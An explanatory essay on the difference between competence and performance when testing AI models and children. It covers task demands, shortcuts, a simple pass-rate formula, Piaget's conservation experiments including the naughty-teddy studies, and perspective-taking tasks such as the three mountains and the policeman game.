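# Competence and performance when testing AI models for understanding

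## What is the difference between having an ability and passing a test of it?

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out what the models can do, such as whether they grasp grammar or can work out what another person believes. Their answers to a test are only indirect evidence of an ability. Since the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence from performance. Competence is the ability or knowledge that the tester wants to find out about, and performance is what a person or model actually does on a given test. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the distinction with two students. One has the competence but fails an exam because anxiety overwhelms her, and the other lacks it but passes by cheating.

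### From linguistics to psychology

The terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined competence as a speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in concrete situations. Natural speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, so a recording of it does not directly show the grammar of the language. Chomsky's theory therefore describes an idealised speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits or distraction. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake, although she knows the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin, by contrast, does not know the language.

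Psychologists adopted the terms to ask a different question. Chomsky assumes that every speaker of a language has mastered its grammar, and asks what that grammar consists of. A psychologist testing a five-year-old wants to know whether the child has an ability yet, and worries that her test may hide it. *Effects of Testing Conditions on Piaget Matrices and Order of Appearance Problems* (Carlson and Dillon, 1979) follows the psychologists Flavell and Wohlwill in treating competence as a person's "true" level of ability, or what one can do rather than what one does. Nobody can measure that level directly, so researchers approximate it from performance on a set of tasks. Carlson and Dillon studied the tasks of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose experiments on children's reasoning gave rise to much of the later argument about hidden abilities.

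Tests of AI models mostly raise the psychologist's question of whether a test result reflects the underlying ability. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, cautions that when a clumsy test underestimates a model, the result is not quite the gap between competence and performance that Chomsky's followers have in mind. He sees a closer parallel in models where several internal mechanisms compete to control the output, so that a mechanism capable of producing the right answer does not always determine the output. The word "knowledge" is also awkward to apply to machines. Millière and Rathkopf avoid it by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition leaves open what it takes for a model to have such a capacity.

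### Two kinds of error

Grammatical knowledge, like reasoning or personality, is a construct, an unobserved property that researchers try to measure with a test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

A task demand is anything a test requires for success other than the ability in question. Children who have the ability may still fail because they misunderstand the wording, forget a piece of information or don't hold back a first impulse. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses arithmetic to distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make a test harder by requiring more arithmetic, while turning the same sums into word problems changes the task demands but not the arithmetic. A test with fewer task demands is therefore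 a purer measure of the ability, though not necessarily a more lenient one. The demand gap is the difference in success between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same ability.

The opposite error occurs when a test-taker uses a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers without the ability being tested. If the longest option on a multiple-choice test is usually correct, a student who always picks it will score well even if she knows nothing about the subject. Testers can detect this with control items, which match the original items except that the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

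A test gives a false negative when someone or something that has the ability fails it, and a false positive when someone or something that lacks the ability passes.

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the ability** | Correct verdict | False negative: a task demand got in the way |
| **Lacks the ability** | False positive: a shortcut, a guess or a memorised answer | Correct verdict |

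A tester sees only which column a result falls in. The question is always about the row.

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) tell students that a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. But Millière and Rathkopf observed that people who study language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to discount good results, and rarely to excuse bad ones. They suspect a respectable motive, the wish to resist anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human qualities into machines. But a researcher who corrects only for false positives will underrate models.

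### How researchers question a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A vision-language model takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text.

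This design gives testers more than one way to test the same knowledge. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate two of them with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can give the model the phrase and directly read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. If the model has learned the English rule of agreement, "are" should be more probable. Alternatively, the researcher can write a prompt, an ordinary-language question or instruction, that asks which word is most likely to come next. The prompt adds a task demand because the model has to process a question about the sentence as well as the sentence itself, and a wrong reply may reflect trouble with either. Chomsky made a related point about people, writing that a grammar describes what a speaker knows, which may differ from what she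 reports about her knowledge.

Researchers cannot always read a model's probabilities directly, because many companies offer their models only through interfaces that restrict access to them. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting outsiders obtain the probabilities of arbitrary words from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

A tester can also let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The written steps become part of the text the model uses to predict its next words, so later steps can build on earlier ones, much as a student can use pen and paper for a sum she could not do in her head. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it may write at greater length. A score therefore always depends on both the model and how it was tested. Elicitation means choosing the prompt,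 examples, tools and room for reasoning that bring out a model's best performance, or training the model further for that purpose.

### A simple model of test scores

A short formula keeps the two errors apart. Let c be the share of items on a test that the ability would solve. Let d be the chance that the test lets the ability show on one of those items, and let s be the chance of a right answer on an item without the ability. Then:

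pass rate = c·d + (1 − c)·s

Task demands lower d. Shortcuts, memorised answers and lucky guesses raise s.

Suppose a system scores 60%. It may have the ability in full (c = 1) but get four in ten answers wrong because of the test's format (d = 0.6). The second term is then zero, and the pass rate is 0.6. Or it may have the ability for only 40% of the items (c = 0.4), on a test with no distracting demands (d = 1), and get a third of the rest right by guessing blindly among three options (s = 1/3). The pass rate is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3, which is also 0.6. A system in the first case has two and a half times the competence of one in the second, but we can't distinguish them by score alone.

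Solving the formula for c shows what is missing:

c = (pass rate − s) / (d − s)

A tester with good estimates of d and s can recover the competence. The formula gives no answer when d equals s, because a system with the ability then does no better on the test than one without it.

Blind guessing is the easiest part of s to estimate. On a question with four options, a guess is right one time in four, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts this guessing rate from a model's score. The correction does not account for shortcuts, which can raise s far above the guessing rate.

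Changing the test is more informative. If a simpler format raises d to 0.9 for the first of the two systems that scored 60%, its score rises to 90%. The second system still scores 60%, because the demands of the original format weren't lowering its score. If the tester instead adds control items that reduce s to zero, the first system still scores 60% and the second drops to 40%.

A simpler format can also raise s. A system with c = 0.2 that must write its own answers, with no task demands hindering it and no chance of guessing correctly, scores 20%. If each question instead offers two options, s rises to one half and the score becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. This increase can look like the recovery of a hidden ability, but it comes entirely from correct guesses.

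Educational researchers have used a formula of this form for decades. *Bayesian knowledge tracing* is a method for estimating from a student's answers whether she has mastered a skill. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey, gives its equation, in which a right answer comes either from a student who has the skill and does not slip, or from one who lacks it and guesses well. The probability that the student has mastered the skill replaces c, which is a share of items, while the probabilities of a slip and a lucky guess correspond to 1 − d and s. The method also shows that one answer on a poor test is weak evidence. If the student is equally likely to have or lack the skill, and d = 0.6 and s = 1/3, a right answer raises the probability that she has it to only 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to about 38%. With d = 0.95 and s = 0.05, the same two answers would move it to 95% and 5%.

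### Can anyone test for a hidden ability?

Some psychologists reject the distinction between competence and performance. *Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process* argues that the number of items a child holds in short-term memory changes from one task to the next, and that no fixed capacity lies behind the changes. On this view, competence is unfalsifiable because nobody can measure it. The complaint has force because, if c, d and s in the formula are all free, a defender of the child or the model can explain away any failure by supposing a lower d.

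The complaint is much weaker once the defender names the demand, because naming it gives a prediction to test. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) tested one such prediction. In a false-belief task, a character sees an object put in one place, and someone moves it while she is away. Children from about age four correctly say that she will look in the old place. But many of the same children fail a version in which she watches the move, leaves and comes back, because they still say that she will look in the old place.

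One explanation is that the earlier success is a false positive. The children may follow a rule that someone who cannot see an object does not know where it is and will get it wrong. This rule gives the right answer when the character missed the move, but the wrong one when she saw it and has just come back into the room. The rival explanation is that the later failure is a false negative, because the question is so trivial that children suspect a trick. Schidelko and Rakoczy gave 165 children aged four to seven modified tasks for which the two explanations predicted different results. The children passed both kinds of task, even in conditions where the simple rule should have produced wrong answers. This result favours the second explanation. It also shows that a control item can carry a task demand of its own, so failing one does not prove that a child was using a shortcut.

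Predictions of this kind can also fail. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. Firestone recounts how researchers removed that obstacle by teaching a chimpanzee named Nim American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax, which strengthened the case that the ability itself was missing. The objection still applies where performance shifts with every change of setting and nobody can say which setting is free of distortion, and in those cases the idea of a single true level of ability may be a convenient fiction.

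### Why both errors matter

A false positive leads people to trust a model too much. A hospital might adopt a model because it passed a medical exam, but if the model was trained on the exam's questions and answers, the pass is little evidence of how it will handle a new patient. A false negative leads people to take too few precautions. A developer might use an awkward prompt to test whether a model can find security holes in software, see it fail, and release it with few safeguards. A user with a better prompt, or with tools the developer never tried, may then get the model to find them.

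These decisions require different measurements. The hospital needs to know how well the model performs when busy doctors use it, and an ability that appears only under ideal prompting is of little use to them. The developer needs an estimate of c, because people who want to misuse the model will work to raise d themselves.

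## Did Piaget's conservation tests underestimate children?

Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance or arrangement changes. Piaget tested it by showing a child two equal quantities, rearranging one of them and asking whether they were still equal. Most children under about six or seven said they were not, and he concluded that these children did not yet understand quantity. From the 1970s onwards, other psychologists altered his procedure and got right answers from many more young children. Some of those children did understand conservation, and Piaget's procedure had hidden it. But a child could pass several of the easier tests without understanding conservation, just by sticking to her first answer.

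### Piaget's number and liquid tasks

Gelman's review *Cognitive Development* (1978) describes the usual number task. An experimenter lays out ten red checkers and ten blue ones in two rows of equal length, with each red checker opposite a blue one. She asks whether the rows have the same number, and five- and eight-year-olds usually say they do. Then she spreads out the red checkers, which makes their row longer, and asks again. Eight-year-olds say the numbers are still equal, while five-year-olds tend to say the longer row has more.

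The liquid task follows the same plan. The child agrees that two identical glasses hold the same amount, the experimenter pours one into a taller, thinner glass, and the child compares the amounts again. Young children typically say that the taller glass holds more. A Macmillan textbook calls them "unshakable" in this belief, and equally unshakable in the right answer a year or two later.

Piaget himself described a less abrupt change. According to *The Concept of Number*, UEfAP's summary of his experiments, children of about five and a half or six often gave mixed answers. A child might say that the amount stayed the same when the experimenter poured the liquid into two smaller glasses, but not three. Or he might say it was the same despite a small difference in level, but not a large one. Between about six and a half and eight, children answered correctly straight away, and some explained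 that the liquid had "only been poured out".

Such explanations matter because anyone can say "same" without understanding why. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* lists three arguments that Piaget thought could lead a child to the right answer. The child may point out that nobody added or removed any checkers (identity), that the longer row has wider gaps (compensation), or that pushing the checkers back would restore the original row (reversibility).

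Piaget took failure on the number task to mean that a child has no concept of number and judges by how things look. *The Years 2 Through 11*, a textbook chapter on his work, notes that his age norms were approximate and that he considered only the order of the stages fixed, so a few children passing at five would be only weak evidence against his theory. A more serious objection is that many of the children who failed may have understood conservation. Gelman complained that researchers treated each standard task as *the* test of an ability and took the result to settle whether a child had it.

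### Asking the question once

One possible reason children fail Piaget's task is that the experimenter asks the same question twice, which psychologists call the repeated-question hypothesis. The first question establishes that the child sees the quantities as equal, and the second tests whether he understands that they still are. The child does not know this, and adults often repeat a question when they don't like the answer. *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?* (Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac, 2012) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a child has washed his hands. The child says yes, but the parent can see that he hasn't and asks again. A child with this experience may take the experimenter's second question as a sign that his first answer was wrong, and change it.

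Adults also read meaning into an experimenter's words. Schwarz's *Judgement in a Social Context* (1993) draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the unspoken rules of ordinary conversation, such as telling listeners what they need to know and not what they already know. Researchers often break these rules to keep their procedure standard. Participants have no reason to suspect this, so they look for a sensible purpose behind an odd remark or a pointless question.

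In *The Potency of Context in Children's Cognition* (1974), Rose and Blank tested the hypothesis by dropping the first question. Six-year-olds watched the experimenter rearrange one of two equal rows, then answered a single question. They made fewer errors than children who took the standard number task. When all the children later took the standard task, those who had begun with the single question still did better.

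Samuel and Bryant extended this experiment in *Asking Only One Question in the Conservation Experiment* (1984). They tested 252 children in four age groups, from about five to about eight, with counters, modelling clay and liquid. One third of the children answered the question before and after the change, as in Piaget's procedure, another third answered it only after the change, and the rest saw only the final display. Each child could make up to twelve errors, and the averages were as follows.

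| Age group | Two questions | One question | Final display only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The children in the last column, who saw only the final display, did worse at every age than the children in the one-question group. If one question were easier only because it involves less talk, or because children could work out the answer from the final display, the two groups should have done equally well. The children in the one-question group must therefore have made some use of having watched the change, as a child who understands conservation would.

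The improvement was small, however. Five-year-olds made 1.2 fewer errors out of twelve when asked one question instead of two, a demand gap of ten percentage points, and they still got more than half of the items wrong. So the repeated question can have misled only some of the children who failed. Baucal and colleagues describe the evidence from eight earlier studies as mixed, since a single question made the task easier in some but not in others.

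### The naughty teddy

McGarrigle and Donaldson suspected that the experimenter's actions, as well as her words, misled children. In the standard task, an adult says something like "Now, watch me" and deliberately changes the length of a row. When she then asks about the row, a child may reasonably suppose that she is asking about its length. She may then record his answer about length as a mistake about number.

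*Conservation Accidents* (1975) describes an experiment that made the change look like an accident. A "naughty" teddy bear escaped from his box and disarranged the materials, and the experimenter then asked her question again. The study tested 80 children aged from four years two months to six years three months on number and length, with deliberate and accidental changes. Only 13 children conserved when the experimenter made the change on purpose, but 50 did when the teddy made it.

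Later researchers have reproduced the effect on a small scale. JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, describes a version with four red and four blue tokens and two pieces of string. The experimenter asks whether one row has more tokens or the two are equal. She then pushes one row of tokens together, either openly or with the bear's paws, and repeats the question. Among 20 children aged four to six, those who saw the deliberate change were right 12% of the time, and those who saw the bear do it were right 62% of the time.

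The teddy experiment does not simply confirm the repeated-question hypothesis, although people often cite the two together. The experimenter still asks her question twice when the teddy makes the change, so if repetition alone told children they had been wrong, the teddy should not have helped. He might help because an accident gives the adult a reason to ask again, since she may want to know what damage he has done. Or he might help because nobody has drawn attention to the length of the row, so the child has no reason to think the question is about length. Both explanations treat the standard task as one in which the child misunderstands the adult, either about why she repeats the question or about what she is asking.

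A third possibility is that the teddy helped children who did not understand conservation at all. The totals of 13 and 50 do not rule this out, because two very different accounts fit them equally well. If no child passed either version without understanding, then at least 50 of the 80 children understood, and only about a quarter of them showed it on the standard version (d = 0.26 in the formula for test scores). It is also possible that only the 13 understood, and that the teddy led 37 of the other 67 to give the right answer for some other reason (s = 0.55).

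### When "same" is the wrong answer

The other reason could be that children enjoy the misbehaving teddy and pay little attention to the row. A child who is watching the bear may simply repeat his first answer, "same", which is still correct. If "same" is always the right answer, the test can't distinguish a child who understands conservation from one who has a habit of saying "same". This applies to any test-taker, including a vision-language model.

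Dockrell, Campbell and Neilson repeated the teddy experiment in *Conservation Accidents Revisited* (1980) and again found more conserving answers after an accident than after a deliberate change. They then tested whether the teddy was merely distracting children into repeating their first answer. When they controlled for this, fewer children gave conserving answers, but the accident still led to more of them than the deliberate change. Distraction therefore explains part of the original result, and the rest is consistent with McGarrigle and Donaldson's view that the standard task misleads some children who understand conservation.

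Another way to check is to set a problem in which the quantity really does change. Light and Gilmour did this in *Conservation or Conversation?* (1983), using model fields enclosed by fences. Rearranging a fence's panels keeps the distance around the field the same but can shrink the area inside. Eight one-metre panels enclose four square metres as a square but only three as a rectangle one metre wide, so a child who says that the two fields still have the same amount of grass is wrong. Light and Gilmour found that children made this mistake more often when the experimenter had a practical reason for moving the fence, so that the change seemed incidental. This context made them more likely to say "same" whether or not it was true.

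Moore and Frye applied the same idea to the teddy in *The Effect of Experimenter's Intention on the Child's Understanding of Conservation* (1986). In their version, the teddy sometimes added or removed a counter instead of only rearranging the row. A child who understands number should notice that this matters. The accident had helped children when the number stayed the same, but it did not help them here, and they tended to answer as if nothing relevant had happened. We would expect this if the teddy encourages children to stand by their first answer.

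Making "same" the wrong answer does not by itself remove the problem. *The determinants of strategic thinking in preschool children* describes a task with one row of six objects and another of five. At first the row of six is longer. The experimenter then changes the spacing so that the row of five is longer, and asks again which row has more. Children can't pass by saying "same", but they can still pass by repeating their first answer. McGarrigle and Donaldson's experiment had the same limitation, since they included strings of unequal length but never changed which was longer.

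| Change to the display | Always saying "same" | Always repeating the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rows, one then spread out | Right | Right |
| Rows of six and five, with the five then spread out | Wrong | Right |
| Two equal rows, one then gains or loses a counter | Wrong | Wrong |

A good test therefore mixes real changes in number with rearrangements that leave the number the same. The real changes control for the habit of repeating an answer. The rearrangements are still necessary because a child who believes that every disturbance alters the number would pass the real changes but fail the rearrangements.

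### Pouring juice into an identical glass

Most experiments on the repeated question compared groups of children, so they could not show which individual children it misled. To identify those children, Baucal and colleagues gave two tasks to 104 first-grade pupils in a suburb of Belgrade, aged seven years two months to eight years three months. One was the standard liquid task, which a child passed only by saying that the amounts were equal and giving a suitable reason. In the other, the experimenter poured the juice into a glass of the same shape and repeated the question.

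In this modified task, the juice looks the same after pouring as before, so children should say that the amounts are equal whether they judge by appearance or understand conservation. Yet 58 of the 104 children changed their answer. On Piaget's account, nothing in the task should have misled them, so the researchers took the change as a sign that the repeated question, or something else about the social situation, had affected them.

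If a second question makes these 58 children abandon a right answer even when nothing looks different, as the repeated-question hypothesis holds, it should also do so in the standard task. All 58 should therefore fail that task, but 11 passed.

| | Failed the standard task | Passed the standard task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed answer after the identical glass** | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| **Kept answer after the identical glass** | 28 | 18 | 46 |
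| **Total** | 75 | 29 | 104 |

The 11 children don't easily fit the hypothesis, but a small amendment can account for them. Baucal and colleagues suggest that the same question means different things in the two tasks. Asking again makes sense when the juice has been poured into a taller glass, because something has visibly changed. When the new glass is identical, the question seems pointless, and a puzzled child may look for a hidden purpose. Schidelko and Rakoczy give a similar explanation of why children fail trivial questions about belief.

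The repeated question explains less well why 28 children kept their answer after the identical glass but failed the standard task. They went wrong only when the juice stood at a new height, as Piaget would have predicted. These children make up more than a third of all the failures.

Still, performance on the two tasks was related. Of the children who changed their answer, 19% passed the standard task, compared with 39% of those who kept it. This difference came mainly from children who took the modified task first. In that group, 5 of the 34 who changed their answer passed the standard task, compared with 7 of the 16 who kept it. Among children who took the standard task first, the researchers found no significant association.

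The order of the tasks also affected how many children changed their answer after the identical glass. When this task came first, 34 of 50 children changed their answer, compared with 24 of 54 when it came after the standard task. The researchers think that a strange first experience made children more alert to what the adult might want, and that they stayed alert to it in the next task.

The next day, 22 of the children discussed the tasks in pairs, and their conversations suggest how the answers changed. A girl named Milica said that the juice in two glasses was now the same. The experimenter, talking over her, asked whether it was the same, and Milica changed her mind, held the glasses together and said that one was higher by "one line". Her partner, who had also said "the same", then agreed with her. In another pair, Maja said that one glass held less and the other more, but she went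 back to "the same" after the experimenter asked twice more. Repeating a question can therefore lead a child to a right answer as well as a wrong one, without changing what the child understands.

Two other children, Aleksa and Jelena, had passed the standard task but changed their answer after the identical glass. When they discussed that task together, Aleksa suggested that the experimenter had poured in "a little bit more juice". If he believed this, his answer did not show a failure of conservation, since adding juice does change the amount. He had found an explanation for a question that otherwise made no sense. Grossen (1988), in *La construction sociale de l'intersubjectivité entre adulte et enfant*, argued for this reason that researchers need to find out what the child thinks the test is about, as well as list its features, because the child is actively trying to make sense of it.

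### What do younger children understand?

If easier versions of Piaget's task can overestimate what children understand, evidence for early understanding has to come from tests that children can't pass by following a fixed habit. Gelman's "magic" experiments come close to meeting this requirement. She and her colleagues showed children aged two and a half to five a small set of objects and then secretly altered it. Sometimes they added or removed an object, and sometimes they lengthened or shortened the row or replaced an object with one of another colour or kind. The children noticed both sorts of alteration. They said that somebody must have added or taken something when the number had changed, but insisted that the number was the same when only the arrangement or the objects' appearance had changed.

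Children could not have passed by always saying "same", because sometimes an object had vanished, or by treating every surprise as a change in number, because sometimes the row had only been spread out. The results are therefore much better evidence of understanding than a right answer in the teddy experiment. They also contradict Piaget's conclusion that a child who fails his task has no concept of number.

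But Gelman did not claim that these children had an eight-year-old's full understanding of number. They succeeded with sets of about two to five objects, and seemed to reason only about numbers they could establish by counting. An older child can see that two long rows match item for item and conclude that they will stay equal, without knowing how many items there are. Piaget's task with ten checkers a side requires this kind of reasoning. Whether a four-year-old "has conservation" therefore depends partly on whether the word covers reasoning about three objects or about any number.

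Set size also mattered in more conventional tasks. Baker and Sullivan (1970), in *The Influence of Some Task Variables and of Socioeconomic Class*, gave 156 kindergarten children tasks with unequal quantities. The children were more likely to conserve when the sets were small and the materials interesting. Interesting materials probably make a child attend more closely without changing what she knows about number, so they seem to remove a task demand. The effect of set size is harder to interpret. A smaller set may make it easier for the child to show her reasoning, or it may let her count and so avoid the reasoning that a larger set requires.

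Vocabulary turned out not to explain why young children fail conservation tests. Gelman reports a study in which Holland and Palermo taught four- and five-year-olds what "more" and "less" mean. The children learned the words fairly easily, but success in learning them was unrelated to success in conservation. Memory may be a better explanation, since Rybash, Roodin and Sullivan found some evidence that children fail the liquid task because they forget something about how the glasses looked at the start.

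Brief training provides another kind of evidence. Botvin and Murray had some first-grade children who had failed conservation tests discuss the problems with children who had passed. Others who had failed only watched the start of a discussion and heard the conflicting answers. Both groups improved dramatically on mass and weight, and also on number and amount, which the discussion had not covered. They were not just copying, because they tended to give different reasons from the children they had listened to. They often said that nobody had added or taken away anything, while the children who had already passed more often appealed to compensation or reversibility.

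Gelman concluded that the children must already have known something about quantity, since so brief an experience could hardly have taught it from scratch. This is plausible, but hearing a good argument may also be enough to teach a six-year-old a new rule if she is nearly ready to discover it herself. If so, the morning's test correctly showed that she lacked the ability, and she gained it by the afternoon.

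Gelman was also wary of some of the boldest claims for early conservation. Mehler and Bever had reported that even two-year-olds could conserve number. When Hunt examined this result, the experimenters who came closest to reproducing it were those who had heard in advance that two-year-olds would do well. Gelman judged that attempts to find early understanding with procedures similar to Piaget's were "on shaky ground", and relied instead on her own, quite different experiments.

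None of the revisions removed the difference between younger and older children. In Samuel and Bryant's experiment, eight-year-olds averaged 3.3 errors on the hardest version, in which they saw only the final display, while five-year-olds averaged 7.3 errors on the easiest.

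## What changed when perspective-taking tests were made simpler?

Perspective taking means working out what another person sees or how it looks to them and, in a wider sense, what they believe. Piaget held that children cannot work out what someone else sees before the age of seven or eight. Psychologists simplified his test, much as they had his conservation tests, and three-year-olds passed several of the simpler versions. Some versions removed an obstacle that had hidden the children's ability. Others no longer required the ability Piaget had tested, so passing them could not show that his test was unfair.

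### The three mountains task

Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder seated a child in front of a model of three mountains and placed a doll at various points around it. *Egocentrism in preschool children* (Hughes, 1975) describes three ways the child could answer. Usually she looked at several pictures and chose first the one that showed her own view, then the one that showed the doll's. In another version she started from a picture and worked out where the doll must be. In a third she built each view out of three pieces of cardboard.

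All three versions gave similar results. Most children under eight could find their own view, but few could find the doll's, and children did not fully succeed until nine or ten. Children between about four and six typically chose their own view again when the experimenter asked for the doll's, which psychologists call an egocentric error. Most later experimenters who used three mountains found the task at least as hard. Neale's eight-year-olds answered correctly about 30% of the time, and his eleven-year-olds 45%.

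Piaget and Inhelder concluded from the egocentric error that the younger children did not know that anyone could have a view different from their own. Hughes objected that a child may know that the doll sees something else but be unable to work out what, and so point to the only view she is sure of. In line with this, Aebli found that children made more egocentric errors if they had to pick out their own view first. This step should make little difference to a child who thinks there is only one view.

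### Hiding from the policemen

Hughes designed a task closer to hide-and-seek. He arranged small walls in a cross to make four compartments, and placed two policeman dolls so that between them they could see into three. The child had to hide a boy doll where neither policeman could see him. The children first practised with one policeman, and Hughes corrected their mistakes. With two policemen, thirty children aged from three and a half to nearly five chose the right compartment on 108 of 120 trials, or 90%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

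He then made the layout more complicated for 20 four-year-olds and 20 three-year-olds, half of whom worked with each arrangement.

| Age group | Two policemen, five compartments | Three policemen, six compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 70% |

The children enjoyed the game, and many of them waited eagerly for still more policemen to appear.

The children might have used a shortcut, such as putting the boy as far from the policemen as possible. Hughes thought this unlikely because they usually put him in the inner corner of a compartment, the part nearest the policemen. Some also moved the boy to a compartment, kept hold of him and looked around to check whether any policeman could see him. But Hughes could not rule out a simpler strategy, such as never hiding the boy next to a policeman. He suggested a control item in which a policeman stands beside a compartment but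 faces away from it.

To hide the boy, a child has to know whether a policeman can see him, but not how he looks from where the policeman stands. The mountains task tests whether a child knows how things look from another position. So even if no child used a shortcut, success with the policemen doesn't show that the mountains task underestimated children, though people often cite it as evidence of this.

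### Whether someone sees a thing, and how it looks

The psychologist John Flavell called these two abilities Level 1 and Level 2. A child at Level 1 understands that another person may see something she can't, or fail to see something she can. A child at Level 2 also understands that something they both see may look different to each of them. *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults* (Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly, 2011) uses the example of a numeral on a table that is a 6 to one person and a 9 to the person opposite. Both people see the numeral, so Level 1 is not enough to work out what the other person would call it.

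Children reach Level 1 first. Hughes describes experiments in which Masangkay and colleagues held up a card with a different picture on each side and asked children what the experimenter saw. Almost all the three-year-olds knew. When the experimenter instead laid a picture of a turtle flat on the table between them and asked whether the experimenter saw it the right way up or upside down, three-year-olds did no better than guessing, while most four-year-olds answered correctly.

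Even younger children show Level 1 perspective-taking when the test involves less talking. In *Level 1 perspective-taking at 24 months of age* (Moll and Tomasello, 2006), an adult came into a room and searched for a toy. One toy lay in the open, and a bucket hid another from the adult but not from the child. Two-year-olds who handed over a single toy chose the hidden one 67% of the time. They did so only 40% of the time when the adult asked for a toy without searching, so they did not simply prefer the toy by the bucket. Eighteen-month-olds chose the hidden toy 38% of the time in both conditions.

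The gap between the levels could still come from task demands, if questions about how things look are just harder to understand. In *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) addressed this by testing both levels with nearly the same method and no questions. Toddlers aged 14 to 15 months watched a man opposite them repeatedly choose one of two pictures. He then moved so that he and the toddler shared a view, and reached for each picture in turn. The researchers measured how long the toddlers looked to find out which picture they expected him to want.

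When screens had hidden one picture from the man and the other from the toddler, the toddlers' expectations depended on what he had been able to see. In seven other experiments, with 206 toddlers, both pictures were in full view but looked different from the man's position. For example, a face that was upright for him was upside down for the toddler. Toddlers did not take account of how the pictures looked to him in any of these seven experiments. The method was nearly the same, so it probably does not explain the difference.

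Adults also handle the two levels differently. In experiments that Surtees and colleagues review, adults counted the dots they could see more slowly when a cartoon figure in the scene saw a different number, even though his view was irrelevant to the task. Surtees and colleagues found no such interference with numerals that read differently from the figure's side. Their participants, who ranged from six-year-olds to adults, could work out what he saw when asked, but apparently did not do so automatically.

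Level 1 and Level 2 are therefore better treated as two abilities than as an easy and a hard test of one. The policeman game did not test the ability that the mountains task was meant to measure, so it did more than remove an obstacle to showing that ability.

The game does count against Piaget's theory, however. He and Inhelder had argued that children under seven or eight could not even construct a straight line of sight, but Hughes's three-year-olds seemed to work out two or three at once. Piaget could therefore be wrong about why children failed his task, even if they did lack the ability it required.

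Before crediting children with an ability because they pass an easier version of a test, a researcher should ask whether the change removed an obstacle or made it possible to pass without that ability. One way to find out is to work out the least a child would need to know to pass.

### Easier tests of how things look

Helen Borke changed the mountains task but still tested whether children could work out how a scene looks to someone else. In *Piaget's Mountains Revisited* (1975), she had Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, drive a toy car around a display and stop to look at it. Children aged three and four turned a copy of the display on a turntable to show what Grover saw. With scenes of familiar things, such as a farm with people and animals, three-year-olds were right about 80% of the time and four-year-olds about 93%. With a model of three mountains, the figures were 42% and 67%.

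Both groups turned the same kind of turntable, so the difference between farm and mountains must come from the scenes. Familiar objects may hold a child's attention better and be easier to tell apart, which would remove a task demand. But animals and houses also have fronts and backs. A child can follow Grover's line of sight to the nearest cow, see that he is facing the cow's face, and turn the copy until that face points towards her, which takes little more than Level 1. The mountains offer fewer such cues, so the results for them are better evidence of Level 2, and children still had some success with them years earlier than Piaget reported.

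Hughes kept the pictures and changed how he prepared the children. He suspected that the pictures caused trouble, because four-year-olds who had to choose a picture of their own view of a cup were right only 57% of the time. When he asked them about the cup's handle instead, they were right 98% of the time. Children don't need perspective-taking to know what is in front of them, so the errors with the pictures must have come from the format.

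In a later experiment, Hughes stood three dolls of different colours back to back on a triangular base, so that he and the child each saw a different face. He tested four-year-olds who had already failed to choose the picture of his view. On a second attempt without help, 2 out of 20 passed. Another 20 first answered questions about which face each person saw and which face each picture showed, and 16 passed. Asking only about the people or only about the pictures helped far less, with 6 out of 20 and 4 out of 20 passing. Of 12 three-year-olds who had failed and then answered both sets of questions, 9 passed on the second attempt.

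The final question was the same for all the children, so the preparation seems to have helped only by removing uncertainty about what the pictures stood for. But Hughes noticed that the children could pass in two easy steps, by working out which doll faced him, which is a Level 1 problem, and then looking for the picture of that doll. The test may therefore never have required much Level 2 perspective-taking, even before he simplified it.

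### Why choosing a picture is hard

Picture tests also create a conflict between where the child is and where she has to imagine being. Suppose a red block stands close to her, a blue one stands behind it, and a doll sits on the far side. The correct picture shows the doll's view, with the blue block in front, so to choose it she has to ignore the fact that she sees the red block in front.

The experimenter can avoid this conflict by asking the child which block would be closest to her if she sat in the doll's place. The child can then use her imagined body as the point of reference and name a block. Huttenlocher and Presson found that eight- and nine-year-olds did much better with these questions than with pictures. Frick, Möhring and Newcombe (2014) write in *Picturing perspectives* that even preschoolers succeed when the conflict is absent, as Newcombe and Huttenlocher showed in 1992.

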